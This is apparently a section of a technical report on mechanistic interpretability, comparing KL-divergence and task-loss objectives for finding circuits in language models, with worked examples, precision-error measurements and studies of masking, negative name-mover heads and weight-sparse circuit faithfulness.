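Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, made KL usable again by measuring the slope at other points as well. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), has four steps:

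1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, and record how much each edge's value differs between them.
2. Blend the two prompts in several proportions. Words can't be blended, so the method mixes their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.
3. Run the model on each blend, and compute the slope of the metric for every edge.
4. Average the slopes for each edge, and multiply by the difference from step 1.

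Hanna and colleagues use five blends, with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean prompt. This takes about five times as much compute as EAP, however many edges there are. Partly corrupting the prompt moves the output away from the original, so the slope of KL is generally not zero. The slope is still zero at the fifth blend, which is the clean prompt, so only the other four contribute to a KL score.

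In the two-weight model, suppose the corrupted state sets both weights to zero, so that the path takes the logit from 0 to 1. The slope of KL with respect to the logit is the current probability of A minus the original 0.731, and its exact average along the path is −0.111. Multiplying this average by the logit changes from removing each weight, −2 and +1, gives w₁ a score of 0.22 and w₂ a score of −0.11. The scores sum to 0.11, the KL from removing both weights.

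The score for w₂ is negative, even though removing w₂ alone increases KL by 0.08. The path removes both weights together, and once w₁ is partly gone the logit is too low, so removing w₂ brings it back up. An EAP-IG score therefore describes a component's share of the change when everything is corrupted at once, and is not just a faster estimate of the damage from removing that component from an intact network.

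The scores also depend on where the blends are placed. With Hanna and colleagues' five blends, the scores in this example are 0.18 and −0.09, about a fifth too small. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) instead takes the slopes at the midpoints of the five intervals, which gives 0.22 and −0.11 here. This takes no more computation, and the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, start at the corrupted prompt and stop one step before the clean one. Applied to KL, that spacing would give 0.27 and −0.13. In this simple model the spacing rescales both scores equally, but in a deep network the slopes of different edges change differently along the path, so the spacing could change how the edges rank.

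The name EAP-IG is used with different objectives. Li and Subramani use it with the log-probability of the correct answer, which is a task objective. Zhang and colleagues, who tested circuits on model errors (see the previous section), use the KL form, with five steps and the full vocabulary at the answer position. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include both forms as baselines for a different method and call the KL version EAP-IG-KL. They note that the KL version suits tasks with several acceptable answers, where a logit difference would require an arbitrary choice of one right and one wrong token.

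### Signed and absolute scores

Which components a researcher keeps can depend on whether they rank them by signed or absolute score. When B is correct in the two-weight model, the first-order cross-entropy scores are −1.46 for w₁ and +0.73 for w₂. Ranking by signed score keeps w₂, the weight that helps with the task, while ranking by absolute score keeps w₁, the weight with the larger effect. Ranking by KL would also keep w₁.

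Syed et al. and Hanna et al. both use absolute scores. Hanna et al. explain that signed scores would produce a circuit that performs better but would discard components with an important negative effect. Taking absolute values therefore brings a task metric closer to a model-matching objective, although the scores still measure only effects on that one metric.

The scores also depend on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging over prompts. If A is correct on 73.1% of prompts, the average slope is zero, so averaging first gives both weights a score of zero. Taking absolute values first gives 0.79 for w₁ and 0.39 for w₂. Exact KL avoids this problem because it is never negative on any prompt. EAP-IG scores for KL can be negative, as the example showed. In their study of model errors, Zhang and colleagues take the absolute values of these scores so that edges with effects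 in either direction can enter the circuit.

KL has its own limitation, which *Beyond Patching* describes as a loss of direction. It measures how much a component affects the output, but not whether the component makes the correct answer more or less likely. A researcher also needs a signed task score to determine that.

### When small KL scores are rounding errors

Because KL has no gradient term, the scores of minor components can be so small that the rounding errors described in the previous section obscure them. If an ablation lowers the logit in the two-weight model from 1 to 0.999, KL is about 0.0000001, and at 32-bit precision the rounding error can be almost as large.

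In November 2026, Yang and colleagues measured how often this affects circuit discovery. They used auto-circuit, a public library, to ablate edges one at a time, restoring each before testing the next. For comparison, they computed KL from the same logits at 64-bit precision. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off.

| Task and model | Median score (32-bit model) | Wrong at 32-bit | Negative at 32-bit | Wrong at 16-bit | Top 1,000 edges recovered at 16-bit |
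|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 Small | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% | 1,449 of 32,477 | 81% | 96% |
| Later year, GPT-2 Small | 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 46% | 3,271 of 32,477 | 7% | 70% |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2% | 0 of 1,272 | 54% | 96% |
| Name completion, GPT-2 Medium (13% of edges) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 59% | 4,401 of 29,999 | 81% | 38% |

At 32-bit precision, the settings with smaller scores have more errors, but the top 1,000 edges are correct in all four. The errors matter more for a search with a very low threshold. For name completion in GPT-2 Small, 84 edges fall on the wrong side of a threshold of 10⁻⁶, but none do at 10⁻⁴.

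The errors are much worse at 16-bit precision. In GPT-2 Medium, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ should select 17,192 of the sampled edges, but the standard score misclassifies 9,829. The error rate alone is a poor measure of a ranking's reliability. On the later-year task, only 7% of scores are wrong, but 30% of the top 1,000 edges are missing.

The usual advice is to replace negative values with zero, which hides the most visible errors and leaves the positive ones in place. Yang and colleagues instead compute the log-ratios from differences between the two models' logits, before rounding to probabilities can do any damage. They also use an equivalent form of KL:

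KL = Σ [p · log(p/q) − p + q]

The extra terms add up to zero, so they don't change the total, but they make every bracket zero or positive. The brackets therefore can't cancel each other, and a series handles the remaining cancellation inside each one. With this method, no scores were wrong at 32-bit precision, and at most 0.02% were wrong at 16-bit.

A more accurate formula for KL doesn't remove rounding errors inside the model. For name completion in GPT-2 Small, the median score is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ when the model runs at 16-bit precision, more than 200 times the 32-bit value, so most of the 16-bit scores are noise from the forward pass. Even with KL computed accurately, the rank correlation between 16-bit and 32-bit edge scores is only 0.63 for GPT-2 Small and 0.39 for GPT-2 Medium. Anyone comparing minor edges should therefore run the model at 32-bit precision as well as compute KL from the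 logits.

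## What each objective keeps when the model is wrong

In the two-weight model with B correct, a search for low task loss and a search for low KL each keep the weight that the other removes. Trained language models also contain components that one search keeps and the other removes. Researchers found the best-known examples while studying a task that GPT-2 Small almost always gets right.

### Heads that lower the right answer

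In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the name-completion task from the earlier sections, usually called indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small has to continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the other person in the sentence. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Three "name mover" heads are mainly responsible for the last step, in which they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

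Two other heads near the output, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head number), also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues replaced either head's direct contribution with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, the logit difference between the right and the wrong name went up. They named these heads negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, so that it avoids a very high loss when it is wrong.

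On this task, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, presumably because ordinary text could also continue with "the" or "his". The label is always the name, so any component that lowers the name's probability raises cross-entropy. Suppose that removing one such component, a negative head, raises the probability from 0.49 to 0.60 while all other tokens keep their relative proportions. A task search removes the head because cross-entropy falls by 0.20, but a model-matching search penalizes the removal because KL rises to 0.025.

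Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit that shows how leaving out these heads could mislead a reader. It omits both the negative name movers and the "backup" name movers, which start copying the name only when the regular name movers are gone. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's 3.56, whereas the fuller circuit's was off by 0.46, so by this measure the simpler circuit looks at least as good.

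The simpler circuit and the model diverged when further heads were removed from both, with the model's logit difference staying much higher. Removing all three name movers from the model, for example, lowered its logit difference by only 5%, whereas someone who knew only the simpler circuit would have expected the behaviour to collapse. The fuller circuit is also incomplete. A search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal left its logit difference as much as 3.09 away from the model's.

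McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later found that the negative heads partly explain this resilience. Once the name movers are gone, the negative heads have no strong prediction of "Mary" to lower, so they stop lowering it. These two heads account for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

McDougall and colleagues also worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They called this copy suppression. The head's weights fit this description, since for about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall most. When McDougall and colleagues ablated everything in the head except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on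 the output remained, measured by KL divergence.

Removing head 10.7 raises the model's loss on web text, so a task search over web text would tend to keep it, while the same search over name-completion prompts would drop it. The name "negative name mover" could also mislead by suggesting that the head deals only with names. On random sequences of repeated tokens, the head suppresses the expected repetition more strongly than any other head in the model.

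McDougall and colleagues warn that searching only for components that help with a task can miss heads like this one and so give an unfaithful explanation. They leave open why such heads form. Head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, which fits the guess about hedging, but the reduction could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

### Heads that copy a wrong answer

The negative name movers make GPT-2 less confident but do not change its top answer. Other heads appear to help produce wrong answers.

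Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, so false examples can mislead them. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, compared prompts with correct and incorrect examples by reading off a prediction at each intermediate layer. Both kinds of prompt led to similar predictions in the early layers. The predictions diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy on prompts with incorrect examples kept falling. A possible cause is a set of late-layer attention heads that attend to the false answers in the examples and copy them. Ablating these heads reduced the effect.

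Suppose the examples in a prompt label several enthusiastic film reviews "negative", and the model then gives a new enthusiastic review the same label. A KL search keeps the heads that copy labels from the examples, because without them the output would shift towards "positive". A task search with "positive" as the correct label removes those heads, leaving a subnetwork that classifies the review correctly despite the examples. A reader who took this subnetwork as an explanation of the model would wrongly conclude that false examples do not mislead the model.

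The subnetwork could still support the claim that the remaining weights can classify the review correctly. The similar predictions in the early layers also support this claim.

Unlike KL, the task objective also depends on which label the researcher chooses here. The label could be "positive", which correctly describes the review, or "negative", which correctly continues the pattern in the prompt. A researcher studying how models learn from examples might reasonably choose "negative", and then the task search would keep the copying heads as well.

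### Components that earn their loss back elsewhere

Copying from earlier examples presumably helps when the examples are right, just as copy suppression helps on web text. Li and Janson prefer KL mainly because of trade-offs like these. On a task where such a trade-off lowers the model's performance, a subnetwork without the responsible components may have a lower loss than the whole model, and a search that selects for task performance can find it.

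For example, suppose a component raises the loss by 0.20 on name-completion prompts, which make up 1% of text, and lowers it by 0.01 on the other 99%. Averaged over all text, the component lowers the loss by 0.0079, so training would tend to preserve it. A task search on name completion measures only the 0.20 increase and removes the component. The resulting circuit completes names better than the model does, so someone studying it would expect the model to be more confident than it is.

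Head 10.7 is active on these prompts and helps set the probability of "Mary", so a circuit meant to explain the model's output on them has to include it. If the circuit is meant to show how the network picks out the name that occurs only once, it is reasonable to leave the head out on the grounds that hedging has nothing to do with finding the right name.

However, KL does not reveal the trade-off. It keeps the component because removing it changes the output, whether or not the component is useful on other text. McDougall and colleagues had to go beyond the narrow task and study web text to explain head 10.7.

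### Weights that raise the training loss

Some connections cause errors without helping elsewhere on the training data. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looked for them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but its parts communicate through only 256 numbers per token. The connections therefore have to share space, so weights that implement a useful connection can create others by accident.

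To examine individual connections, Turner and colleagues trained a second small network that replaces the neurons with more interpretable features. They then multiplied out the weight matrices to get the direct effect of one unit (a token, position, feature or output logit) on another. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights". They call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

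They scored the same virtual weights on the same text for both of this report's objectives. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it, using the variance formula from the previous section. Its helpfulness is the average rise in training loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

For a weight that acts directly on a logit, the two differ by a single term. Suppose that the weight adds a to the logit of token j, which has a probability of p under the model. Turner and colleagues derive the change in loss from removing the weight:

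change in loss = log(1 − p·(1 − e⁻ᵃ)) + a·y

where y is 1 if token j really comes next and 0 if it does not. The exact KL has the same form, with the model's probability in place of the observed outcome:

KL = log(1 − p·(1 − e⁻ᵃ)) + a·p

For a direct link between two tokens, *a* is the same in every context. The two scores then agree on average if token *j* comes next as often as the model predicts.

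One such link runs from "IN" to "utions". It is the largest of the direct weights from "IN" to the output, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so y is always 0 and the weight can only increase the loss. Suppose it adds 2 to the logit of "utions" and the model gives this token a probability of 0.001. Removing the weight then lowers the loss by 0.0009 and gives a KL of 0.0011. Both numbers are small because other paths through the model already make "utions" very unlikely. In the actual model, the weight's effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". A KL search that has to keep its circuit small would probably drop this weight too, but because it hardly affects the output, not because it increases the loss.

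The two searches differ in how they treat harmful weights that affect the output. One feature in the model responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest virtual weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those weights far down the list, but the feature's most harmful weights remained mixed in with helpful ones near the top. A KL search would keep many of these harmful weights, while a task search would remove them.

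Harmful weights were common but mostly weak. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful on average, although many of these were too close to zero to be sure. The total harm in the sample was about a thirteenth of the total benefit. In a separate sample that included more weights from the extremes, the weights with the largest effects were all helpful. The two objectives should therefore mostly agree about a model's strongest connections, at least in a network this small.

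Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised test loss by only 0.01 from the full model's 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Pruning by effectiveness therefore removes a lot of interference without any labels, but it leaves the harmful weights that matter most.

A circuit made only of helpful weights would suggest that every connection in the model has a use, and readers could not use it to explain errors that come from accidental connections. A circuit selected by KL can include those connections, but readers may then look for a purpose they don't have. Turner and colleagues hope to remove the interference and recover the circuits that training favoured, and helpfulness is the more direct measure for that purpose.

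### Changes that cancel out

A single virtual weight usually helped on some tokens and hurt on others. When Turner and colleagues measured the change in loss over batches of 16,384 tokens, it was typically positive for some batches and negative for others, even for weights that clearly helped overall. They used a billion tokens to estimate the average effect of each weight in their random sample.

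If the gains and losses cancelled exactly, the weight would behave like the noise in Li and Janson's example, which changes a model's predictions but not its average loss. Suppose a component changes the model's answer on ten prompts out of a hundred, five from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, and the average loss stays the same. Any penalty on size is enough to make a task search remove the component. A KL search removes it only if the reduction in the size penalty outweighs the increase in KL divergence from the ten changed answers.

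The smaller circuit would have the same accuracy as the model but would fail on a different set of prompts. Someone who used the circuit to predict whether the model answers correctly would be wrong on the ten prompts that only one of the two gets right.

### Keeping only the prompts the model gets right

Before searching for a circuit, researchers often discard the prompts that the model answers incorrectly. On the remaining prompts, the label is also the model's top answer, so the choice of objective might seem irrelevant.

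Filtering reduces the disagreement. In the two-weight model, the error term for w₁ is −1.46 when B is correct and +0.54 when A is correct, so keeping only the prompts where A is correct narrows the gap. A task search would still discard w₂ because the model is right but not confident enough.

Filtering can even create a disagreement between the two objectives. Suppose that A is correct on 73.1% of the prompts, which matches the probability the model assigns to it. Over all prompts, removing w₂ raises the cross-entropy by an average of 0.083, which equals the KL. If the researcher discards the prompts where B is correct, removing w₂ instead lowers the cross-entropy by 0.19. The model is well calibrated on the full set but underconfident on the filtered one, because A is correct on every prompt that remains and the model still gives it a probability of only 0.731.

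The filter would not settle the dispute over the negative name movers either. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences that Wang and colleagues generated, so nearly all of them would pass if the filter counts that as a correct answer. The negative heads would still lower the right name's probability on those sentences.

The share of prompts that pass also depends on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 Small's failures on name completion, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, so a filter would discard about one prompt in five. Mueller and colleagues measured 92% when the model had to produce the correct name, and 100% when that name only had to be more likely than the other name. For Llama-3.1 8B, a much larger model, the two figures were 71% and 100%.

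The benchmark also includes arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (which the prompt states), and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. When the models had to produce the answers themselves, their accuracy was as follows.

| Model | Name completion | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction | Science (easy) | Science (challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
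| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 Small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

In 17 of these 24 combinations, the model fails on more than a tenth of the prompts, and in eight it fails on more than half. These models are small by current standards, but they are typical of those researchers search for circuits. On the colour questions, GPT-2 Small's accuracy rises only to 30% when it has to rank the four options, and guessing would give 25%, so the answer format doesn't fully explain its failures.

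A filter that keeps only the additions Qwen answers correctly would leave 37% of the prompts. These may well be the easier sums, in which case a circuit for them would not show how the model handles the harder ones. If the aim is to explain why a model answers 48 to 13 + 25, the filter discards that prompt. Using KL on the remaining prompts does not solve this. Heads that copy false answers, for example, cause most of their errors on prompts that the filter removes, so neither objective would show how they do it.

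### Predicting the model's failures

A subnetwork that captures how a model makes errors should help predict when it will make them. *Circuit Condensation* tested this in August 2026 with circuits trained to match the original model's output. The method alternates between cutting the lowest-scoring edges and training an adapter, a small set of added weights, to bring the KL divergence between the two outputs back down. It does not train on labels because they would let the adapter relearn the right answers through the remaining edges, and the circuit would no longer describe the original model.

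The test compares the circuit's score for the correct answer with its scores for the alternatives to get a margin for each prompt. If the circuit is a good guide to the original model's failures, this margin should be lower on prompts the model gets wrong. The AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a lower margin than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

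Eleven combinations of model and task were suitable for the test. Eight involved making a verb agree with its subject, and three involved continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. In these combinations, the original models failed on between 5% and 37% of the prompts. Name completion was unsuitable because the models failed at most 2% of the time.

The condensed circuits reached a median AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits with the same number of edges but unchanged weights, and did better in ten of the eleven cases. The margins also helped identify which answers to trust. Keeping the 70% of prompts with the largest margins raised accuracy from 78.1% to 91.1%, compared with 84.4% for the unmodified circuits.

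This shows that a small circuit trained to match a model can predict many of the model's failures. It does not show that KL is better than cross-entropy for predicting them, because the unmodified circuits were also selected using edge scores based on KL. The two groups differ in whether their weights could change.

The unmodified circuits did better when they could be larger. When they were large enough to perform the task nearly as well as the full model, they scored higher than the condensed circuits in all eleven cases, with a median of 0.981. But four of these circuits were the entire network, which predicts its own errors perfectly by definition. In the other seven cases, the median was 0.931, compared with 0.829 for the condensed circuits. The original weights therefore contain the information about failures, but it is spread over many more edges.

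The adapter makes it harder to infer the original model's mechanism from the condensed circuits. It was trained on 2,000 prompts per task to match the original model's outputs, including the wrong ones, so it could have learned to reproduce the model's errors through a different computation. Performance falls to chance when every edge is closed, which shows that the adapter cannot do the task without the circuit, but the remaining edges may no longer do what they did before training. The circuits also don't match the original models exactly. On verb agreement, median accuracy was 77.7% for the condensed circuits and 76.4% for the original models, so the circuits must have answered some prompts correctly that the models got wrong.

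## How a search for low task loss can assemble a subnetwork the model does not use

In the examples so far, the subnetworks found by a task search were misleading mostly because they left out components, such as the heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the right answer's score. A task search can also produce a subnetwork that does something the original model never does, because choosing which components to delete is a way of training a network.

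Suppose a model has to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". One component adds 3 to the logit of "she" relative to "he" when the name is female and subtracts 3 when it is male. Another component does the opposite. The two cancel, so the model gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 whatever the name is. A task search deletes the second component, and the remaining subnetwork gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.953. If the researcher swaps the labels, the search deletes the first component instead and does equally well on the swapped task. The subnetwork's rule therefore depends only on the labels, even though the full model's output follows neither rule. A KL search would delete both components, because that keeps KL at zero, while deleting only one raises it to 0.86.

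Deletions can also cancel each other. Deleting one component might lower the logit of the right answer by 4, and deleting another might raise it by 5. Each deletion disrupts the model badly, but in a search based only on the final loss, the pair counts as a small improvement.

A search can look for such combinations among a huge number of possible masks. GPT-2 Small has roughly 32,000 edges, and there are more than 10²⁹² ways to keep 100 of them. Specifying one of these masks takes about 970 bits, while specifying a rule that assigns one of two answers to each of ten names takes only ten. Nearly all of the masks leave a useless network, but the search succeeds if it finds a single one that works.

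### Masks on untrained networks

Networks with random weights give the clearest evidence, because they have learned nothing for a mask to reveal. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) builds on an earlier experiment in which Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the others to their random starting values and trained it again. The smaller network often did as well as the full one. Zhou and colleagues found that it did worse if they froze the deleted weights at their starting values instead of at zero. Their explanation is that these weights had mostly been moving toward zero during training, so setting them to zero continued that movement, which would make masking a form of training.

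They then applied masks to networks with untrained weights. A random network recognises handwritten digits about 10% of the time, which is chance. Keeping only the weights that had ended up large in a trained copy raised this to nearly 40%. Next they trained the masks by gradient descent on the task, with every weight frozen at its random value. In some runs they also multiplied each layer's weights by the ratio of total to kept weights, to make up for the missing ones. The table gives the best test accuracies. The last three networks in the table classify small colour images into ten categories.

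| Network | Trained mask, random weights | Trained mask, rescaled random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Images, 2 convolutional layers | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Images, 4 convolutional layers | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Images, 6 convolutional layers | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended this to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its algorithm gives every weight a score, runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Deleted weights still get score updates, so they can return. A randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, cut to 30% of its weights, classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly, the same accuracy as a smaller network, ResNet-34, with fully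 trained weights. The random weights in that test had equal size and random signs. Accuracy was 68% when the weights were drawn from a normal distribution instead.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result with a counting argument. Let q be the small probability that a given subnetwork has weights close enough to those of a good network. If there are S subnetworks, the probability that none of them is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network grows because S grows quickly. This treats overlapping subnetworks as independent, so it is an intuition rather than a proof, but their experiments are consistent with it. Accuracy was best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible subnetworks. It also rose when they widened the network while keeping the same number of weights, which suggests that having more subnetworks to choose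 from helps in itself.

Transformers behave in the same way. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied several masks to one random weight matrix, so that each mask produced a different layer. The resulting model scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two translation benchmarks, using BLEU, which compares a translation with human reference translations. With word embeddings from a trained model, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, 98% and 92% of what fully trained transformers achieved.

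A random network can perform a task well after masking, so good performance after masking does not establish that the network could do the task before. However, the masks that achieve this keep far more of the network than a typical circuit does. A search limited to a few dozen components has fewer options, and the results from random networks do not show that it could assemble a working circuit of that size.

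### Masks on trained networks

A mask search has more useful weights to choose from in a pretrained language model. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared masking with fine-tuning, the usual method of training a model's weights on a new task. They froze BERT's weights, added a random classifier on top, and trained masks on the task labels. On eleven tasks, including sentiment classification and reading comprehension, masked BERT always scored within a point of fine-tuned BERT. But on the task with the least data, another model, RoBERTa, scored only 69.2% with masking, compared with 78.2% with fine-tuning.

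The masks changed what the model represents. In the original BERT, the top layer's representations of positive and negative film reviews were mixed together. After masking, a straight boundary almost separated them, as it did after fine-tuning. For two of the tasks, Zhao and colleagues gradually changed the masked weights into the fine-tuned ones, and accuracy stayed nearly constant, so the two methods seem to reach the same region of good solutions. Few people would use a fine-tuned BERT to explain how the original works, and there is little reason to treat a masked one differently.

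Different random starting points gave different masks with similar performance. A model with redundant parts could produce this result even if every mask picked out weights the model uses, but then no single mask could be called the mechanism. The trained weights clearly mattered too, because performance was poor when the search began by deleting 95% of them. Performance was also poor when the search began by deleting only 1%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the mask having too little freedom to adapt the model.

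Conmy and colleagues ran a control to test whether circuit searches can produce circuits that a network does not use. They took a small trained transformer that can continue repeated sequences, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They made a scrambled copy by permuting parts of its attention matrices, which destroyed this behaviour but kept the average size of its internal values. Then they searched both networks for a subnetwork whose output matched the trained model's.

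Every method got much closer to the target in the trained network, so the searches were detecting something real. However, the methods adapted from Cao and colleagues and from Michel and colleagues also made progress in the scrambled copy when ablation set values to zero. When ablation used values from another input instead, only the mask training adapted from Cao and colleagues made progress there, and it made less. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

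The score in this control was KL divergence from another network's output, which served the same purpose as labels in a task search. The control therefore doesn't show that KL offers no protection when the target is the model's own output. If the scrambled network had been compared with its own output, the KL would have been zero before any deletion, and the search would have had nothing to learn.

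### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

The circuits that Gao and colleagues found are a good test case because they are small enough for a person to read in full. The models have very few nonzero weights, and the circuits are made of small nodes, such as single neurons, single channels of an attention head, or points where a layer reads from or writes to the values all layers share. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

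They find a circuit by training a mask on the task loss plus a penalty on size. The mask keeps the same nodes at every position in every prompt. They then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final logits to lower the loss, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. They tune the search settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs. The labels therefore influence the choice and number of nodes, the final logits and the search settings.

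At the same task loss, the circuits in the weight-sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. A search with this much freedom could presumably exploit either kind of model, so the difference probably reflects how the models are built. But it doesn't show that the model uses any particular circuit the search found.

The main check was to ablate only the circuit. The resulting damage shows that the model needs the circuit's nodes, but a node can be necessary and still have a different function in the full model than in the circuit.

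Better evidence that the model uses a circuit comes from testing the circuit's predictions on the unpruned model. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should also make it close a flat list with two. Both changes caused the predicted mistakes in the full model, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that the search had merely assembled would be unlikely to predict new mistakes like these, so the case that the model uses this circuit is much stronger than it would be from task loss alone.

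Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, under which a circuit should still work when the nodes left out of it are set to any values they take on ordinary text. They replace those nodes with their average values instead, because early results suggested that the stricter test was much harder to pass. They argue that this makes the circuits only slightly less faithful, since unusual internal states should harm performance much more often than they help. That is probably true of deletions chosen at random, but the search selects deletions by their effect on the task loss, so it can find the rare combinations that help.

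### Circuits that do a different job from the model

Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), the replication mentioned in the first section, tested whether this happens. Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and looked for circuits for three tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" after a name. The circuits looked interpretable, and those in weight-sparse models were usually smaller than those in ordinary models. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages because zeroing usually gave much smaller circuits.

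One test replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, although neither word makes sense there. With about 30 nodes, the pruned model reached a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% for the correct word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Circuit size is therefore some evidence of whether the model does the task, but a researcher who looked only at the 30-node circuit could not tell that its task was made up.

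The circuit for the real task had problems too. It used one attention head, which in the original model attends from the last word to the name. In the circuit, the head attends equally to every word, because the search deleted all the nodes that compute its attention pattern. The circuit still works because the nodes it kept for carrying information respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. A reader would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, but the original model does locate it.

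Drori also compared the activity of individual nodes in the original and pruned models. In a circuit for a task like name completion, one node responds negatively to female names, but in the original model it responds positively to male names. Another node in that circuit depends on the gender of the first person mentioned and lowers the logit of "him", but in the original model its value at the last word does not depend on that person. A node in another circuit detects questions only after pruning. These comparisons are the most direct evidence against the circuits because they do not depend on the choice of an overall faithfulness score.

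Another test compared circuits with the model on new prompts. In prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right continuation is the pronoun for the first person, here "him". The two people had opposite genders in all the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people have the same gender, only the first rule gives the right answer.

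The original model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone. Drori ran the search from 100 different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. In many of these, the circuit gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would. Searches with the same settings and similar scores thus led to circuits that made opposite predictions about the model.

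Part of the explanation may be layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard overall size. Suppose the values before the last normalisation step have a total size of 10 in the original model, of which 1 favours the right answer. After rescaling to a size of 1, the right answer gets 0.1. If pruning leaves values with a total size of 1, of which 0.5 favours the right answer, rescaling changes nothing and the right answer gets 0.5. The circuit contributes half as much to the right answer as the original model before rescaling, but five times as much after it.

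Drori found that pruning did shrink these values. When each rescaling used the original model's factor instead, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Using the original factor also made circuits generalise better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so the rescaling can't be the only problem. Drori notes that the search settings were tuned separately for each case, which makes the 100 runs less independent than they look.

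These results apply most directly to Drori's own circuits. Drori acknowledges that replacing removed nodes with their average values instead of zeros might have given more faithful circuits, although with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Drori also measured how many of the 20 most important nodes each circuit contained, ranking nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was removed from the original model. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and may only have kept the model's values in their normal range, so Drori did not rely on this measure. Drori criticises the pruning method but leaves open whether weight-sparse training makes models easier to understand.

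One reader objected to the comparison with random networks, arguing that someone who searches through enough oddly shaped scraps of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that this doesn't make it pointless to examine a screw for its purpose. The objection is partly right, because showing that a search can find circuits by accident doesn't prove that it found a particular circuit that way. But since it can, a circuit needs some evidence beyond its task loss, such as the attacks that Gao and colleagues predicted. The same reader had also mistaken the random-network results for the lottery ticket hypothesis, and withdrew this after another reader pointed out that lottery tickets are trained after the search, while the masked random networks are never trained.

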